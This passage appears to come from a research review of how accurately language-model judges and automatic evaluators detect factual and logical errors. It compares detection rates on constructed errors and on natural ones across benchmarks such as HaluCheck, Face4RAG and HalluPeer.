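A judge can also reach the correct verdict without finding the error. HaluCheck asks judges to identify the altered words as well, and scores the result with F1. On English text, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.43 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73, so some correct rejections must rest on the wrong words.

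HaluCheck divides its errors into obvious, moderate and subtle ones. On text, moderate errors were the hardest to detect, with an average detection rate of 76.7%, compared with 81.6% for subtle errors and 87.5% for obvious ones. A published example suggests why subtle errors were easier to detect than moderate ones. In a passage about the song "There! I've Said It Again", the subtle version changes a songwriter, a year, part of another year, a record number and a number of weeks, and adds an invented citation to *Variety* magazine. Each change to a fact is small, but the judge needs to detect only one error, and the invented citation may be the easiest.

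The agent records are closer to a test of factual consistency, because the judge can compare each step with the user's request and the tools' output. In one altered record, a database returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8. Judges detected about 84% of such misreadings on average, and about 82% of tool-calling errors. They detected only 73% of planning errors, in which the agent bases its plan on an unsupported assumption.

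Planning errors are also harder to define. In one example, an agent is looking for the films of an Australian actor. The altered agent decides to check Australian science fiction films first, reasoning that local actors often appear in them. Some readers would consider this a reasonable guess. People who checked a sample of the edits rated 92.2% of those in the English agent records as valid, but only 84.1% of those in the Chinese ones, so some of the "errors" that the judges missed may not be errors.

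Most judges scored close to 50% on the Chinese agent records, the same score a judge would get by giving every record in a balanced set the same verdict. Average detection rates for agent errors were high, so many of these judges were probably rejecting correct records too. On the English records, larger models had little advantage, with GPT-5.4 scoring less than six points higher than the small open model Qwen3-8B.

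### What the source changes

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much a judge gains from having the source by giving the same judges the same texts with and without it. Most of the errors were natural ones that people had marked, but those from HaluEval were constructed.

One example from RAGTruth concerns the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The answer was that the passages did not contain enough information to give a cost, but one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts without the passages, but flagged the answer when it had them. A judge can't check a cautious refusal like this without the passages, so the error is easy to miss.

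Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims from a collection of 11 test sets. The models' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Opus costs at least ten times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the weakest judge with the source scored 18.8 percentage points higher than the strongest judge without it. These claims depend on particular documents, so general knowledge helped much less than it did with HaluCheck's encyclopaedia passages.

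Giving a judge the source can reduce false alarms without helping it find more errors. On news summaries from FRANK, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences but also slightly fewer of the wrong ones, so the detection rate alone would have made the source look slightly harmful.

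The wrong source can instead make a judge appear better at finding errors. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source that belonged to a different RAGTruth answer, the share of marked errors it found rose from 60.7% to 76.1%. The judge was making more complaints, and some happened to match real errors. Its false complaints also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. With the right source, it found 92.3% of the errors and made 7.5 false complaints per correct answer.

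These RAGTruth figures depend on the rule for matching the judge's complaints to marked errors. In a larger comparison with 562 marked errors, the judge caught 366 without the source and 514 with it under a generous rule. Under a stricter rule, based on overlap in the quoted words, having the source brought no clear gain. The results on the 1,100 claims are better evidence because the judge's verdicts there need no matching.

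### Extra material that helps or hurts

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question and might add it to the judge's prompt. On FRANK, adding a human-written summary undid most of the benefit of giving the judge the article, and the share of correct sentences that it flagged rose from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated the summary as a list of permitted statements, so a correct sentence about something the summary left out looked unsupported.

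On HaluEval's questions, which have a single correct answer, balanced accuracy was 85.2% with the supporting text and 91.9% with a reference answer instead. Most retrieval-augmented answers are more like summaries, because there are many good ways to write them. A correct reference answer about Arle might leave out where the lorries run, and a judge that compared other answers with it could wrongly reject one that included this.

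Even giving the judge the question can cause false alarms. Without any supporting text, the judge flagged 54% of HaluEval's correct answers when it had the question and 20% when it had the answer alone. It may have rejected answers that differed from its own. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may explain part of the gap. With the supporting text, the judge flagged 15%, not much lower than with the answer alone. This further suggests that the wording of many HaluEval answers reveals whether they are correct.

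Giving the judge HaluEval's long source articles raised its accuracy on summaries only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge could not use such long sources. Faulty labels may also have limited the gain, since Zhang and colleagues found unsupported sentences in some of the summaries labeled correct. Asking the judge to restate the article before judging lowered its accuracy to 66.5%.

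A judge may not need the whole source. In a test on 166 answers from RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source in total. With this selection, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, but made slightly more false complaints. The selection could leave out evidence the judge needs to catch logical errors. For example, a sentence that gives another explanation for an event may share few words with a false causal claim about it. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint was a safer improvement. It reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer and barely changed the share of errors found.

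### Judges that supply the missing step

A judge with the right source can still accept an unsupported conclusion if it fills in something the argument leaves out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *LogicGraph*, where they gave language models a set of facts and rules and asked for as many proofs of a conclusion as possible. The models made the errors themselves, and the task involved no retrieval.

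Judging with reference proofs, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with human verdicts on 71.5% of whole proofs, its reasoning version on 83.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro on 83.9%. Agreement rose to 95.2% when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp only translated each step into formal logic and the theorem prover Prover9 decided whether the step was valid.

In one flawed proof, a model concludes that something is "controlled" because it is "operational" and has "dispensers". The premises include a rule connecting these, but the proof doesn't cite it. Prover9 rejected the step, while the language-model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues call this a systematic bias, but they illustrate it with a single case. Their agreement figures don't separate wrongly accepted steps from wrongly rejected ones. In another example, a judge rejected a valid step because the step combined several operations.

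The missing rule was given in the problem, so the judge overlooked only a missing citation. In a retrieval-augmented answer, the missing premise may not be in the reference. A judge evaluating the claim "The filters cut roadside soot by 30%" has probably learned that filters can reduce soot. If it adds this knowledge to the reference, the false causal claim will look well supported. That could help explain why judges miss such errors, but Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

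A theorem prover could help with some of Face4RAG's logical error types. For example, it would not derive from the Arle reference that every inspected vehicle gets a grant. Whether it catches a false cause depends more on how the language model translates the answer. If the translation includes "the filters caused the drop" as a separate relation, the prover can't derive that relation from the Arle reference and will reject it. But if the translation includes only the filters and the drop, the causal claim is lost before the prover can check it, as can also happen when an evaluator splits an answer into statements.

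### Which errors remain hard

The clearest remaining weakness is checking whether a particular source supports a particular claim. In REFLECT, the best judge preferred the original to a version with an unsupported or misattributed claim in only about half of the pairs, although an unknown share of the failures were ties. Judges also miss unfounded assumptions in agents' plans more often than they miss misread results. Such claims and assumptions can sound reasonable, and to catch them the judge has to notice that the evidence is missing.

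The recent evidence on Face4RAG's logical types is much thinner. None of these five studies measures how often recent judges catch false causes, confused conditions or false inclusions in retrieval-augmented answers, so they don't settle whether the weaknesses that Xu and colleagues found with GPT-4 persist. The scores for the errors they do cover may also be out of date, because stronger models have appeared since these tests.

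Face4RAG could supply some of the missing evidence. It has 274 answers with logical errors and 394 correct ones. Someone could run a current judge on the whole answers, and then on the same answers split into statements the way RAGAS does. The difference in J would show whether splitting still makes a better model miss false causes. However, the answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. A new set of edits, with more than 28 false causes, would be a fairer test.

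## Whether scores on constructed errors carry over to errors that models make

New edits could show how well current judges catch constructed false causes, but false causes that models produce may be easier or harder to catch. Some of the earliest evidence comparing constructed errors with natural ones comes from news summaries.

### Detectors that learned from constructed errors

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained detectors on constructed errors and tested them on errors that summarisation models made. One method of constructing errors used the FactCC rules, which swap names, numbers and pronouns or add "not". The other used a paraphrasing model to rewrite correct summaries and kept its tenth-best attempt, which was more likely than its best to have changed the meaning.

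They did this for two collections of news summaries. Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail stay close to the wording of the article, while those in XSum compress a BBC article into one sentence, mostly in new words. For each combination they trained three detectors, one that judged the whole summary and two that judged each grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across the three detectors, where guessing gives 50%.

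| News collection | Constructed errors used in training | Score on new errors of the same kind | Score on summarisers' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Rules | 94.8–96.4% | 72.3–76.7% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Paraphrases | 91.2–97.8% | 64.4–72.1% |
| XSum | Rules | 94.3–96.1% | 50.9–53.6% |
| XSum | Paraphrases | 95.9–97.9% | 51.6–54.2% |

On XSum, the detectors were almost perfect on constructed errors but barely better than guessing on errors that models made, so testing them only on constructed errors would have made the problem look solved.

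Goyal and Durrett then sorted the errors by hand. In XSum summaries by the model BART, 60% of the errors added material that wasn't in the article. Errors were rarer in CNN/Daily Mail, where 14% of summaries had any, and most of these errors misreported an event because the model had merged sentences. One summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The rules produced errors about events almost only by swapping pronouns, so a detector trained on the rules' output was trained on very few examples like this.

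Natural errors were better training data only when they came from the same collection as the test summaries. The best detector trained on 2,000 hand-labelled XSum summaries reached 78.7% on XSum. On CNN/Daily Mail, no detector trained on those summaries got above 55.9%, while every detector trained on constructed errors reached at least 64.4%. Changing the summariser mattered much less. When Goyal and Durrett excluded one summariser's output from the training data, the score on that summariser's errors changed by less than three points, and sometimes rose. But all of these summarisers were trained on the same collection, which probably made their errors more alike.

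Belikova and Rykov have a useful way of describing such results. They treat a score as a property of a detector and a test set together. In simplified form, the score of detector d on test set B is

S(d; B) = the average of μ(d's verdict, correct label) over the items in B

where μ is the rule for awarding marks. One of the XSum detectors scored 97.9% on constructed errors and 54.2% on natural ones. Both scores are correct, and neither is the detector's accuracy in general. They consider scores from two test sets directly comparable only if the sets are similar enough in what counts as an error, the unit that gets a label, the marking rule and the mix of items.

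The detectors in this experiment were trained on constructed errors and could have learned features specific to them. A prompted judge has had no such training, so its scores might carry over better. Face4RAG is a good test of this because Xu and colleagues labelled its synthetic and natural answers by the same procedure and ran the same evaluators on both.

### What went wrong in 1,200 natural answers

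For the natural part of Face4RAG, Xu and colleagues collected 200 questions with references and had six models answer all of them. Annotators judged 441 of the 1,200 answers inconsistent. Of these, 73.78% contained hallucination errors, 28.31% knowledge errors and 6.96% logical errors.

These percentages correspond to 318, 122 and 30 errors in 431 answers. An answer can contain more than one error, and one error by ChatGLM3 fitted none of the families. The paper doesn't explain the missing ten answers, which may have had no error type recorded. The next table gives the counts for each model, recalculated from the published percentages.

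| Model | Inconsistent answers out of 200 | Hallucination errors | Knowledge errors | Logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55 | 37 | 20 | 2 |
| Qwen | 58 | 37 | 21 | 6 |
| ChatGLM3 | 73 | 46 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 67 | 15 | 4 |
| Baichuan2 | 81 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Alpaca2 | 94 | 71 | 24 | 7 |

The contrast that Xu and colleagues draw between Qwen and GPT-4 looks smaller in error counts than in shares of each model's errors. Qwen made six logical errors and GPT-4 made four, but GPT-4 made 30 more hallucination errors than Qwen, which lowered the share of its other errors. GPT-4's answers were nearly 80% longer than Qwen's, so it had more room to add unsupported details.

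The evidence that the six models have different error profiles is only moderate. A chi-squared test, which checks whether differences between groups are larger than chance would usually produce, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the share of hallucination errors. The gap between GPT-4 and Qwen would be significant if it were the only comparison, but it is the largest of 15 pairwise comparisons.

The natural and synthetic answers differ much more clearly. Hallucinations make up 68% of the errors in the natural answers but are the defining error in only 22% of the synthetic negative samples. The figures for logical errors are 6% and 30%. The 30 natural logical errors are 15 overgeneralisations, seven causal confusions, four confusions of conditions and four false inclusions.

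### Predicting the detection rate on natural answers

L-Face4RAG rejected 92.2% of the synthetic negative samples but only 75.96% (335 of 441) of the inconsistent natural answers. The 95% interval for the rate on natural answers is about 72% to 80%.

One possible explanation is that models make more of the errors that L-Face4RAG finds difficult. This can be tested by reweighting, which means taking its detection rate for each family of synthetic errors and averaging these rates according to how common each family is in the natural answers. If w is a family's share of the natural errors and d is the synthetic detection rate for that family, the predicted rate is the sum of w × d:

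0.677 × 97.0% + 0.260 × 95.8% + 0.064 × 82.8% ≈ 96%

The three terms are for hallucination, knowledge and logical errors. The same calculation with all nine error types also gives about 96%. So the natural mix should have been easier for L-Face4RAG than the synthetic one, because it contains more hallucination errors, which L-Face4RAG nearly always caught in the synthetic set. If the prediction were right, L-Face4RAG would have missed about 18 answers, but it missed 106.

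No other mix of the three families would explain the result either, because the predicted rate would be 82.8% even if every natural error had been logical. If the prediction is based on the nine types instead, nearly half of the natural errors would have to be false inclusions to bring it down to 76%, and only four were.

Overall accuracy fell much less, from 93.4% to 87.75%, because most of the natural answers were correct and L-Face4RAG accepted 94.6% of those, almost as high a share as in the synthetic set. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the share of missed errors tripled.

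The same calculation works for two of the altered versions of L-Face4RAG that Xu and colleagues ran on both sets:

| Version of L-Face4RAG | Predicted detection rate | Observed detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96% | 76% |
| No logic check | 94% | 71% |
| RAGAS's decomposition | 86% | 66% |

The predictions put the three versions in the right order but are 20 to 24 points too high. They also underestimate the benefit of the logic check, which caught 23 more of the inconsistent natural answers instead of the predicted nine or so. Since only about 30 natural errors were logical, some of the additional errors it caught were probably of other types that the first check had missed.

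### Where the missing 20 points might come from

The calculation assumes that an error of a given type is equally easy to detect in both sets. Its failure suggests that the natural errors are harder to detect than synthetic errors of the same type.

Such a difference is most likely among hallucination errors. Some of the synthetic ones are entirely off topic, and a model that has just read the question and the reference will rarely write an answer like that. A natural hallucination is more likely to be one invented detail in an otherwise supported sentence, such as a claim that an Arle filter grant "covers half the cost". If L-Face4RAG caught natural knowledge and logical errors at the same rates as synthetic ones, it must have caught only about 70% of the natural hallucination errors, compared with 97% of the synthetic ones. Xu and colleagues don't report detection rates for natural errors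 by type, so this is a guess.

The number of errors in each answer may matter as much as their subtlety. Inconsistent natural answers have about two faulty segments on average, while synthetic negative samples have 3.3, and L-Face4RAG rejects an answer if it finds a fault in any segment. If every faulty segment had the same independent chance of being caught, a detection rate of 76% with two faulty segments would imply a chance of about 51% for each. The rate with 3.3 faulty segments would then be about 90%, so around 14 points of the 20-point gap could come from natural answers having fewer faults rather than subtler ones. These assumptions are crude, because faults in the same answer are often related and many natural answers have only one.

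Wrong labels could also contribute to the gap. If annotators had rejected some good answers and L-Face4RAG had rightly accepted them, its detection rate would look too low. About 22% of the 441 labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole gap. That rate is high, but individual annotators for TRIVIA+, another set of natural errors, were wrong about as often even after training. Without agreement figures for Face4RAG, it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from labelling.

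The error types may not match exactly either, since they come from the prompts in one set and from annotators in the other. An annotator might label an unsupported causal claim a hallucination when it would count as causal confusion under the prompts. Such mismatches would put some errors under the wrong type but could not explain a rate of 76%, because the rate for every family is higher than that.

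Finally, the calculation assumes that each answer contains only one error. Some natural answers contain two types of error, which should make them easier to reject, so accounting for this would probably widen the gap.

Because Xu and colleagues had annotators label every segment, researchers could test this more directly by running L-Face4RAG on the same segments in both sets and comparing its detection rates for single faulty segments. If the rates were similar, the gap would come mainly from the number of faults. If they differed greatly, the natural faults would be harder to find.

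### Rankings of evaluators

A developer choosing between evaluators may not need accurate detection rates if the evaluator that does best on constructed errors also does best on natural ones. Xu and colleagues ranked five evaluators on each of their own two sets and compared those rankings with the ranking on seven public test sets. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.9 for both sets.

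The paper doesn't report how well the evaluators' rankings on the synthetic and natural sets correlate, which is more relevant here. That rank correlation works out at 0.8. On the natural answers, RAGAS overtakes RefChecker, and FELM narrowly overtakes FActScore. With only five evaluators, a random order would agree at least this well about 7% of the time. L-Face4RAG also came first by a wide margin on both sets, and without it the correlation is 0.6.

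The natural set also shows that an evaluator can outrank another and still be less accurate than accepting every answer. About 63% of the set's answers are correct, so accepting them all would give about 63% accuracy. FELM scored 55.0% and FActScore 54.7%, so their order hardly matters to anyone choosing an evaluator for these answers.

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested whether rankings carry over with many more data points. They had language models damage correct texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They then scored the results with seven automatic metrics, each with several settings. A good metric should give lower scores to more heavily damaged texts, so each metric received a mark, r_syn, for how well it tracked the level of damage. It received another mark, r_hum, for how well it tracked human ratings of real outputs.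 The final measure was the rank correlation between the two lists of marks:

MC = ρ(r_hum, r_syn)

If MC is close to 1, the damaged texts rank the metrics in nearly the same order as people's ratings do.

MC varied widely. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 for questions in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, from 0.04 to 0.83 for news summaries, and from 0.28 to 0.49 for translation from English to Czech. For a collection of questions in English, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.87, depending on which model had damaged the texts and whether its prompt included examples. Eigler and colleagues conclude that damaged texts are a reliable substitute for human ratings, particularly in question answering. That seems fair for their best settings, but a developer without human ratings could not tell whether their own setting was one of these.

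Translation from Czech to Ukrainian gave high values, from 0.79 to 0.95, mainly because the metric ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters by default and so failed on Ukrainian in both tests. The quality of the damaged texts had little to do with it. A few very weak evaluators at the bottom of both lists make the lists agree more closely. One outstanding evaluator at the top has the same effect, as L-Face4RAG did in the comparison of five evaluators.

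The metrics in this experiment, such as BLEU and COMET, score a text mainly by comparing it with a reference text. None of them checks whether retrieved documents support the text, so the results are only indirect evidence about evaluators of factual consistency.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* reports a closer comparison, which ranked 14 language models as judges by their accuracy on the constructed errors in HaluCheck and again on errors that models had made by themselves. The rank correlation was 0.83 for Chinese text and 0.93 for English text. The judges range from small open models to some of the strongest available in early 2026, and their accuracy on the English text runs from 54% to 85%. Almost any reasonable test would put models so different in roughly the same order, but judges of similar strength would be harder to rank.

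The candidates were closer in the test on agents' records, where 13 of the 14 models scored between 65% and 73% on the constructed English records. The correlation with scores on natural errors was only 0.44, which is not statistically significant, but the correlation for the detection rate alone was 0.87. Perhaps a model that rejects records readily does so wherever the errors come from, which would raise its detection rate in both tests without making it a better judge.

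### Training on constructed errors in newer work

The best evidence that skill at finding constructed errors carries over comes from *HalluPeer*, the test set of peer reviews. *HalluPeer* trained the model Qwen3-32B on reviews with inserted errors. Two experts checked 1,161 real reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference against the papers reviewed and found 20 false statements. The trained model flagged all 20, along with 22.1% of the other reviews.

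The same model had also judged constructed errors in reviews from that conference, with and without the training, so its results on the two kinds of error can be compared. The false-alarm rates for the constructed errors are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Qwen3-32B | Constructed errors detected | False alarms | Real errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 61% | about 36% | 95% | 29.5% |
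| With training | 85% | about 13% | 100% | 22.1% |

Training clearly helped with the constructed errors. With real errors, it raised the number found from 19 to 20, which could easily be chance. Its main benefit there was fewer false alarms, a genuine improvement but smaller than the constructed test would suggest. Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt, found 17 of the 20 and flagged 0.3% of the other reviews, so it would be the better choice for most purposes.

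The real errors were easier to detect than the constructed ones, the opposite of the pattern in Face4RAG. This may be because experts reading more than a thousand reviews of technical papers will notice a claim that a paper lacks an experiment it plainly contains, but may miss a slightly wrong number. Any errors the experts missed would count as correct text, so a model's flags on them would count as false alarms. The trained model's perfect score on only 20 errors is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 84%.

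Humans also wrote these reviews, so the experiment shows that training can carry over to natural errors, but not whether it carries over to errors that language models make. The trained model would be tiring to use by itself, because it flagged 272 reviews to find 20 errors. When the researchers separately checked 200 passages it had flagged in a larger collection, they confirmed only 11 errors.

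Fine-tuning worked less well in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. The researchers trained two smaller Qwen3 models on 5,000 samples from HaluCheck, half of which had constructed errors. Both models improved on other samples from HaluCheck. On test sets from other sources, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on agents' records.

Only the result for agents involves natural errors. For the English text, the researchers had a language model write wrong answers to questions from HaluEval, so those errors were constructed too. Training on one set of constructed errors can therefore make a model worse even at finding constructed errors from another source. The researchers attribute this to differences in error types and context complexity, much as Goyal and Durrett did for summaries.

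### Error frequencies in other tasks

The natural answers in Face4RAG are replies to general questions in Chinese, and other tasks can produce a very different mix of errors. For example, annotators found 15 cases of overgeneralisation in the 1,200 answers, but that rate can differ in other tasks.

Overgeneralisation seems to be far more common in summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy in the prompt did not prevent this. Compared with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation.

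Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as an error. Peters and Chin-Yee include changes of tense, so they treat "the drug is effective" as broader than "the drug was effective" in a particular trial. Annotators for Face4RAG might well not have marked that change. Research papers also give models more opportunities for this error, because they usually state which patients took part and under what conditions, and a short summary tends to drop such details.

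The mix of errors can change how much better one evaluator looks than another. Based on their detection rates for synthetic errors, RAGAS would reject about 90% of inconsistent answers with the natural mix in Face4RAG, and FELM about 55%. If half of the errors were overgeneralisations and the rest followed the Face4RAG mix, the predicted rates would be about 75% and 62%, reducing RAGAS's lead from 35 points to 12. These predictions are probably too high, as they were for L-Face4RAG, but the lead would also shrink with more realistic rates because RAGAS misses more overgeneralisations than FELM does.

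A developer who wants to weight detection rates in this way needs to know how often each type of error occurs in their own system's answers. The number of answers they would have to label to find out depends on the task. To find 30 overgeneralisations, they would have to label about 2,400 answers at the rate in Face4RAG, but about 115 at the lowest of the three models' rates for research summaries.
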